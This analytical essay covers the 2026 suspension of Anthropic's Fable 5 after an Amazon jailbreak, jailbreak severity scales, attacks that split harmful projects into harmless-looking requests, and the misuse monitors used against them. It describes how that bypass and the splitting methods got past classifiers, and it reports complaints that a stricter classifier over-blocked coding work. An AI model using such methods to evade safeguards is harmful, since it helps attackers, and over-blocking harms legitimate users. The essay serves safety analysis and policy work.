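Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 relied on its safeguards to keep everyone else from using those hacking abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking them.

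Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to do things its safeguards should have stopped. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Washington time. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes running a script that got its last answer from Fable 5 just before 10 pm. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the US had never before used these powers to restrict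 an AI model.

On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, describing "significant progress" in the talks. Anthropic added a classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

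### The government's grounds

The government has said little publicly about its reasoning. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials at first offered only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, and it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. CNAS also mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

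There is a reasonable case for acting quickly, although officials have not set it out. A complete break would have given the public abilities that Anthropic thought only vetted defenders should have. On 12 June, it may not have been clear how far the bypass extended. The developers' argument also relies on quick repair, but Anthropic had judged this break minor and left it open. If a developer repairs only the breaks it considers serious, an outsider who distrusts its judgement of severity has a reason to step in.

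That case doesn't explain everything the government did. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted users. It applied to foreign nationals, although an American criminal could have used the same technique.

Other motives may have played a part. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Willison quotes an Axios article in which someone familiar with the administration's thinking said that restoring access might simply require an "attitude fix". This is a single anonymous remark, so it is only weak evidence that the negotiations involved more than the severity of the jailbreak.

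### Anthropic's reply and who supports it

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In its first statement, it described a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June it also acknowledged the exploit code, and said its own tests showed that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is the most important comparison because anyone can download it.

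Several of the company's claims have no public confirmation from anyone else.

| Anthropic's claim | Support from others |
|---|---|
| The Amazon researchers obtained only routine defensive work | Katie Moussouris read their report and agreed |
| Weaker models gave the same results | Rests on Anthropic alone |
| No tester had found a universal jailbreak | Rests on Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time | Rests on Anthropic alone |
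| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Known only from Anthropic, though the government did lift the controls |

Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic asked to read the report, told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her. She said the researchers had used open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for the flaws. The researchers then got their results through several manual steps.

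Her description helps Anthropic, since nobody found an unknown flaw in software that people depend on. But if the flaws were easy enough for every model to find, the company's comparison can't show how much more Fable 5 would have done on harder software after the same bypass. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models, but the comparison it published covers only the results in the Amazon report. A better test would use the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. CAISI may have done this when it tested the safeguards, but the only published verdict, shown in the table, is about the safeguards in general and not this bypass.

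Most independent commentators thought the government had overreacted. Willison called the situation "a mess" and worried that officials would ban any model that could help people secure their code. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the details. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board, questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all and asked for a predictable process if they do. CNAS, writing before access returned, treated the jailbreak's severity as unresolved. The commentators' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly had the same few facts, many of which came from Anthropic.

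### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks unlock only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

The exploit code doesn't fit well in that group. In July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block, which places exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a more serious category than the safety margin. Moussouris described the code as scripts for testing whether a fix had worked, and defenders do write such scripts. But the same code also shows that an attack works on a system without the fix, so at least one result looks more than minor by Anthropic's own list.

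Anthropic's objection to the suspension doesn't depend on this detail. It said that one narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases across the industry. This is persuasive because the UK AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks in every system it tested. If any jailbreak defeated the argument that safeguards prevent misuse, the rule would fail every model, including those with the strongest protections, and wouldn't help regulators tell which models were more dangerous.

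A narrow jailbreak can still do a lot of damage. The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks is most useful for biological weapons, where Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In hacking, one answer can be enough if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues more generally that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk subjects.

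The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak also depends on what counts as universal. In Fable 5's model card, which CNAS cites, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the Institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts over many turns. Anthropic evidently didn't count this as universal, presumably because it worked on too few kinds of request. Even so, a jailbreak that lasts through a long task seems more worrying than the multistep method for finding planted flaws described in the Amazon report, yet the Amazon report led to the suspension.

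### The repair

The new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, Fable 5 may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on that technique, and earlier research on rapid repair suggests that variations are harder to block.

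When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the repair took very little away from attackers, unless the technique could also have unlocked harder tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do. The published evidence doesn't show whether it could.

The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests from legitimate users, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before the change. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic promised to improve the classifier over the following weeks.

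As part of the settlement, Anthropic also agreed to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share its fixes with them for testing. It is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. These steps should make it less likely that officials hear about a jailbreak from another company and have to guess how serious it is.

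They don't settle what would count as serious enough. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds like a licence, but there was no agreed standard for granting one.

### A scale for severity

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. Two of the axes, capability gain and breadth, describe what an attacker gets, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

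| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one success takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing that other tools can't already do | Work at an expert's level, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
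| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, and ease of weaponization measures how much skill with language models it takes to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak could therefore be very hard to use and still help an expert hacker a great deal. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.

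The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the examples of a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which gets CJS-4, and a harmless example of a common database attack copied from tutorials, which gets CJS-0.

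The calculated level is a floor. Reviewers may raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software
- no repair is likely soon
- the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other open problems

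#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained a way into computers all over the world, so capability gain would be high.

Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker's capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The model did the same thing both times, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

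The 2021 version also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. If the jailbreak worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, lowering the total. Yet it would have revealed the kind of flaw that Anthropic lists as a reason to raise the level. Under Anthropic's own scale, then, a narrow jailbreak can be very serious. To defend Fable 5, the company can't rely on narrowness alone and needs its claim that weaker models could do the same work.

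If that claim is right, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, so this rating isn't independent support for its position.

### Measuring against what competitors release

It makes sense to measure uplift against other tools, but this means a safeguard can appear to improve when a competitor releases a stronger model. Anthropic has tested GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on the ExploitBench set of browser flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other popular downloadable models never succeeded.

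A jailbreak that gives the public Mythos-level help with writing exploits would have scored high on capability gain before anyone could download a comparable model. With GLM-5.3 available, the same jailbreak could score close to zero, even though the safeguards failed just as completely. If a developer's jailbreaks drop from CJS-3 to CJS-1 over a year, it may have built better safeguards, or it may have done nothing while other developers released comparable models.

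The same comparison also affects what Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic wants them to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and regards finding flaws those models can easily find as low-risk. As those models improve, more requests fall into the low-risk category.

Companies could also use one another's weak safeguards as an excuse. FAR.AI found in tests that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to jailbreak. If competitors' jailbroken models count as available tools, the least protected strong model sets the baseline, and every other developer can describe its own failures as informational.

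Part of this objection has a good answer. Developers need a severity scale mainly to decide which reports to deal with first, and for that purpose the extra help an attacker gets today is the right thing to measure. Blocking Fable 5 from finding flaws that any scanner can find would hinder defenders without stopping attackers, who would use the scanner instead.

But a developer arguing that its safeguards prevent misuse also needs to know whether they work, and a score that depends on competitors doesn't measure that. The easiest solution would be to publish two scores, one comparing the jailbroken model with other available tools and one comparing it with the same model without safeguards. Computer security has a precedent in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual way to rate software flaws, which separates a base score for the flaw itself from scores that change with circumstances.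 Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with this system.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a different remedy, a minimum standard of defences some developers already use. If the companies with the weakest safeguards adopted it, other companies would find it harder to use the baseline as an excuse. The standard couldn't do much about models that people download and alter.

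### Who does the scoring

Anthropic's draft lets the developer grade its own failures. The rule against lowering a score helps less than it might, because the developer still chooses the score for each axis. It decides which other models to test, how much effort to put into testing them, and whether their answers are as good as its own model's. A company that wanted a low level could find one rival model that produced a similar answer and set capability gain to zero without breaking the rule.

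Publishing the criteria makes this harder, since an outsider with the same jailbreak could repeat the comparison and publish a different score. That works only if the outsider can get the jailbreak, which a developer has good reason to keep confidential. The Amazon case is encouraging in this respect because Anthropic gave the report to an expert who was free to disagree with it, although Anthropic chose the expert.

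CNAS would give the job to the government. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variations and test them on models from across the industry. They would then judge four things:

- universality, meaning how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on
- depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task
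- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the resulting content is and whether people could get it elsewhere
- diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the method

Trying variations would help answer the question Anthropic's published comparison left open, and separating depth from universality would clarify how serious the UK Institute's jailbreak was. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5, so it isn't neutral either. A company and a government that disagree would probably both accept a score more readily if two separate teams had reached it.

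### The industry version

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework, but has no confirmation that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write the framework. The Forum scores four qualities, similar to those in Anthropic's draft, from zero to three. It groups capability gain and breadth as severity, and ease of use and ease of discovery as likelihood. The scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

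The baseline still moves as other models improve, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. The Forum adds that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, and that companies should handle it through their ordinary policies and security ratings. A jailbreak gets the top score of three for capability gain if the model can attack about as well as it would with no safeguards. This score includes a comparison with the unguarded model, though not as a separate number, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools still can't get a high score for capability gain.

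The Forum is taking comments on the draft framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Even a finished framework would not by itself settle a case like Fable 5. Anthropic has promised to start work on a repair immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, but its draft does not specify a severity level at which it would withdraw a model. CNAS lists possible responses, ranging from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access, and says the government should match the response to the risk. If Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand on a response to each severity level, they could have spent June testing what the Amazon technique could unlock.

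## Harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests

In decomposition, an attacker splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers elsewhere. The project can succeed even if every safeguard works as designed on every request. A severity scale for jailbreaks doesn't cover this attack, because it needs no jailbreak.

As a harmless example, suppose a restaurant tells its chatbot to keep the recipe for its best-known sauce secret. A customer asks whether the sauce contains nuts, whether vegans can eat it, how long it keeps in the fridge and whether the smoky taste comes from paprika. A good chatbot should answer, since people with allergies need to know, but a cook who collects enough of these answers can make the sauce.

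Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing applies here too, because the harm lies outside the message or conversation that a classifier reads. In this case, the harm comes from combining the answers. A more accurate classifier therefore helps less than it does against jailbreaks. Examining more of the project helps, and how hard that is depends on where the attacker splits it.

| Where the parts are | What a monitor would have to read | What gets in the way |
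|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | Everything in the conversation so far | Harmless requests in between |
| In several conversations on one account | The account's history | Deleted records |
| On several accounts | The histories of accounts that belong to the same person | False identities and resellers |
| With several developers' models | Several companies' records | Companies see only their own traffic, and nobody monitors some models |

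### Harm as information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring harm by how much an attacker learns over many answers, instead of asking whether any single answer is forbidden. Suppose the attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question. Before using the model, they give the correct answer a probability of p₀. Afterwards they give it p. The leakage is

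p × log(p/p₀)

The logarithm measures how much more likely the correct answer now seems to the attacker. Multiplying by p makes the measure also depend on the attacker's final confidence in that answer. Increases from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but an attacker who is 90% sure is much more dangerous.

In the sauce example, suppose the cook starts with 1,024 equally plausible recipes and each answer rules out half of those that remain. Using base-2 logarithms gives the leakage in bits.

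| Answers received | Probability of the right recipe | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.16 |
| 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

More than half of the leakage comes with the tenth answer, even though it only halves the list, as the first answer did. Nothing in the tenth question alone would justify a filter blocking it.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on the total information that a series of answers can leak. If each answer can leak at most ε, whatever the attacker already knows, then k answers can leak at most kε, plus a term for answers that depend on one another. That term is zero for the sauce. In that example, one answer can leak at most one bit, which happens when the cook has only two possible recipes left, so ten answers can leak at most ten bits.

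The limit also shows how much usefulness the restaurant would give up for safety. To keep the total for ten questions below one bit, it would have to hold each answer to a tenth of a bit. One method in the paper is to answer a random share of questions and return nothing for the rest. The chatbot could then answer only 10% of the time, even for customers with nut allergies. To allow for 100 questions, it could answer only 1% of the time. Other methods may give up less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method of this kind restricts what legitimate users can learn, especially when their questions are close to the forbidden one.

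The theorem is hard to apply because it requires a list of everything attackers might already know, and nobody has one for pathogens. It also assumes that the safeguard has no memory, since an attacker can always open a new conversation. A developer that can link one person's requests could answer the first few freely and stop later, so a customer who only asks about nuts would lose nothing. A developer that can't link requests therefore faces a much harsher trade-off between safety and usefulness.

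### Experiments with split questions

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt ran one of the first experiments, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A weak model without safeguards split the task, a strong model with safeguards answered the harmless-looking parts, and the weak model assembled the result. They tried this on Python scripts that Claude 3 Opus had generated, with GPT-4 as the judge.

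Glukhov and colleagues ran a similar test on biology and chemistry questions that a filter had flagged as unsafe. With one small attacking model, splitting the biology questions scored 0.95 on their measure of leaked information, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. Splitting also set off fewer alarms, about 0.3 per attack compared with 1.2 for the jailbreak.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in both experiments. An attacker doesn't need to split a request that the model will answer anyway, and strong models didn't refuse the example tasks that Jones and his colleagues gave. Two Claude models also answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection that Glukhov and colleagues drew on.

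Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite existing questions to be more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They kept the questions on which several strong models agreed on the answer (4,042), then those that Claude refused (1,227), then those that weak models usually got wrong. That left 50 multiple-choice biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. A weak model could send the strong one up to twelve queries per question.

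| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct with the best splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered almost none of the original questions but 48% of the parts they were split into. This is a problem for the developers' case because it suggests that attackers will turn to splitting as jailbreaks get harder, and that red-teaming for jailbreaks won't measure that shift.

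The percentages need careful reading because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, and with 50 questions a gap of a few points means little. The answers counted as correct are the ones that strong models agreed on. Answering one exam question is very different from finishing a project. Splitting also did worse than asking directly when Brown and colleagues tried it on questions that the strong model was willing to answer.

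### Monitors that read the whole sequence

The obvious reply is to show the monitor more of the requests. Researchers usually score monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

In Brown and colleagues' test, a small open classifier that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on the same kinds of attack raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers then had the monitor keep the 30 most suspicious requests from a user's history of up to 400 and judge them together. This raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained small classifier's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The monitors still raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

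Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that rereads the sequence of requests as each new one arrives. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, turned Chen's examples into full records of an AI agent at work, with 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task had three to thirteen requests, usually about seven.

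Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless records. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks. One that saw the whole conversation caught 96%, so the extra context cut the share of missed tasks from 22% to 4%. For splitting within one conversation, this is a strong result for the developers' side. (Constitutional Classifiers++ applies the same idea to a single exchange.)

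There are reasons to discount this evidence, however. The monitor that read single messages already had an AUC of 0.90, which means many of the individual requests can't have looked very harmless. In many of the records, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end. One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages. Pramod and colleagues also warn that a good score doesn't show how the monitor would perform against an attacker who is trying to beat it.

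The 10% allowance is also far too high for a public service. If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a harmful project, then out of a million conversations, the monitor would catch nine or ten harmful ones and flag up to 100,000 harmless ones.

Pramod and colleagues were more concerned about timing. They gave credit only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions met this standard in 33–50% of harmful tasks, and most of the other flags came too early. An early flag is a nuisance when an agent is doing someone's office work, but it mostly helps a developer trying to stop a weapons project, provided that the monitor had a reason for it. It usually did, since only one of 21 early flags that the researchers inspected had nothing harmful before it.

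The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused the harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes, but an investigator reviewing the account might not, because a refused attempt is still evidence about the user.

### Adding up flags on an account

An attacker may split a project across conversations that each look harmless, so the developer has to combine weak signals to detect it. As an invented example, suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each of an attacker's requests and a 1% chance of flagging each of a harmless biologist's, and that the flags are independent.

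| Rule for reviewing an account | Attackers caught | Harmless biologists caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag in 10 requests | 40% | 10% |
| Three or more flags in 10 requests | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| At least one flag in 100 requests | 99% | 63% |
| Three or more flags in 100 requests | 88% | 8% |

With ten requests, neither rule works well. The one-flag rule catches 40% of attackers but also 10% of the biologists, and the three-flag rule catches almost nobody. With 100 requests, the three-flag rule works fairly well. This supports Anthropic's expectation that long weapons projects are easier to stop.

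But suppose the attacker spreads the same 100 requests evenly across ten accounts that the developer can't link. The chance that at least one account collects three flags falls from 88% to 11%. Account review therefore depends on how well the developer knows who is behind each account. Flags also aren't independent in practice. If a classifier misses one request about a subject, it will probably miss the next one like it, so long projects may be harder to notice than the table suggests.

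Developers don't have to wait for flags to accumulate, though. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists tips from outside partners and public sources, along with the company's own detection tools, among the ways Anthropic finds misuse. One flag can also be enough if somebody investigates it, as happened in the most informative of Anthropic's biological cases.

### What Anthropic found in practice

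The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that they intended harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff investigated further because the work was planned for a military institute. They found a relay platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations. The platform's developer had also built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

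Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

So a single flag exposed a whole platform, a much better result than counting flags would have produced. But banning the operator caused very little delay, and because one company's classifiers were strict, the sensitive questions went to another company's model. Anthropic doesn't say how much that model helped.

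In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The exchanges all took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. If that is right, the safeguards limited uplift even though they didn't end the project.

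In the third case, Anthropic found more than a dozen customers using one reseller's account, the reverse of the usual problem of one person with many accounts. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. A monitor reading the account's history would see a jumble of unrelated work, and an identity check would identify only the reseller. The last two cases involved toxins with possible medical uses, and Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design.

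These cases are better evidence about access than about splitting, because the scientists mostly asked for help with dual-use research without splitting it up. In the clearest example of splitting in Anthropic's report, which is outside biology, an Iranian operator with free accounts in 16 single-user organisations built tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller jobs over later sessions.

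A group in northern Yemen used Claude to work on missile-guidance software, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. The safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group still got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Harmful work can also be divided between different companies' models. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of fake people, while other developers' models suggested replies for paid workers and made pictures. At least 25,000 people talked to the fake profiles within two weeks, and the fraud wasn't visible from any single conversation.

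Anthropic shared what it found with the other developers in this case and in the chikungunya case. That helps with bans, but it happened after Anthropic had worked out what was going on. To catch a project earlier, companies would have to compare weak signals about users whom none of them yet had good reason to suspect, which would seriously intrude on privacy. Even then, they would miss any part of the project given to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

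Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't protect this kind of research. It wants to combine them with checks on users and their institutions, enough stored data to identify misuse, and trusted access for the most sensitive work. Checks on institutions look the most promising. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A human team can review 35 projects properly, but not every account that asks about viruses. The search would miss someone working alone without an institution.

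### Does splitting a project take expertise?

Developers can also reply that to split a project well, an attacker has to know what the parts are, what to ask about each and how to tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who knows all that already has much of the expertise the safeguards are meant to withhold. Splitting would then be a problem mainly with trained attackers, whereas Anthropic's first threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns people with only a basic technical background.

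The field evidence mostly fits this. The biological cases involved professional scientists, and Anthropic says the weapons developers it caught already had expertise in the hardware they were working on. However, these are only the people Anthropic noticed and chose to write about, so novices may also be splitting up their projects without appearing in the evidence.

In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, however, the model that split the questions was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer and scored close to random guessing on those questions by itself. It still did far better with GPT-5's help. A novice might therefore be able to leave the splitting to a model with little more expertise than their own.

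That is a real problem for the expertise argument, but multiple-choice questions make reassembly easy because the right answer is among the options. Someone with a real project has to notice when a part is missing or wrong without a list of options to choose from, and also has to do the physical work.

The expertise argument looks weaker for hacking, which involves less physical work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those for which it had enough detail. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, but that "orchestration" does, meaning roughly the ability to direct AI tools through a whole operation. Orchestration is also a skill, and dividing up work is a large part of it, but it isn't the specialist knowledge that the expertise argument relies on.

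So the argument probably holds for a novice with a long laboratory project, at least for now, but it offers little reassurance about cyberattacks. It will weaken as freely available models get better at planning, because planning is the part of the expertise that those models would supply.

### How to test the argument

Researchers could test the expertise argument without using a dangerous subject. They could pick a harmless craft that weak models know little about, such as repairing a rare type of antique clock. A developer would then set up a test version of its safeguards that treats the craft as forbidden, and volunteers would try to get a broken clock running. Some would be complete beginners and others would have repaired simpler clocks.

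The researchers would randomly assign a third of each group to use only a weak model without safeguards, a third to use that model and a strong model with safeguards, and a third to use the strong model without safeguards. The expertise argument would hold for projects like this if beginners with the safeguarded model repaired no more clocks than beginners with only the weak model. If they did almost as well as beginners with the strong model without safeguards, the argument would fail, and the safeguards would have given very little protection. About 40 people in each of the six resulting groups would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one.

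The same trial could test the monitors. The developer would set its account review to a false-positive rate it could accept in normal use, perhaps one harmless account in 10,000, and record whether it would have banned each volunteer before the clock worked. Some volunteers should be allowed to open new accounts or use a second company's model. Comparing them with the rest would measure how much protection is lost when an attacker splits a project across accounts or companies, which neither the benchmarks nor Anthropic's cases show.

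## False alarms and the gaps they force in dual-use science

Developers could catch more harmful requests, whether split up or not, by making their classifiers stricter. They hold back because this would also block more legitimate work, which in biology is hard to tell apart from misuse. The Irish Times quotes Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, as saying that the information behind a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine.

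A classifier scores each exchange by how harmful it seems, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower cutoff misses less harm but blocks more legitimate requests, which are called false positives. Better training improves this trade-off, but only up to a point. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker could type the same question word for word, and a classifier that uses only the text has to treat them alike.

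The SecureBio tests described earlier show the trade-off. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, but it also answered fewer of the harmless ones.

### Why most blocked conversations are harmless

Malicious users are so rare that even an accurate classifier is wrong nearly every time it blocks a conversation. Suppose a company handles 10 million biology conversations a week, of which ten are malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 0.5% of the rest. In an average week it correctly blocks 9.5 conversations and wrongly blocks about 50,000, so only about one in 5,300 blocked conversations is malicious.

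The table adds a looser and a stricter setting for the same classifier. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Malicious conversations caught | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmless blocks per malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (80% detection, 0.05% false positives) | 8 | 5,000 | 625 |
| Middle (95% and 0.5%) | 9.5 | 50,000 | 5,300 |
| Strict (99% and 5%) | 9.9 | 500,000 | 50,500 |

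Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches one more malicious conversation every two and a half weeks and blocks 450,000 more harmless ones every week.

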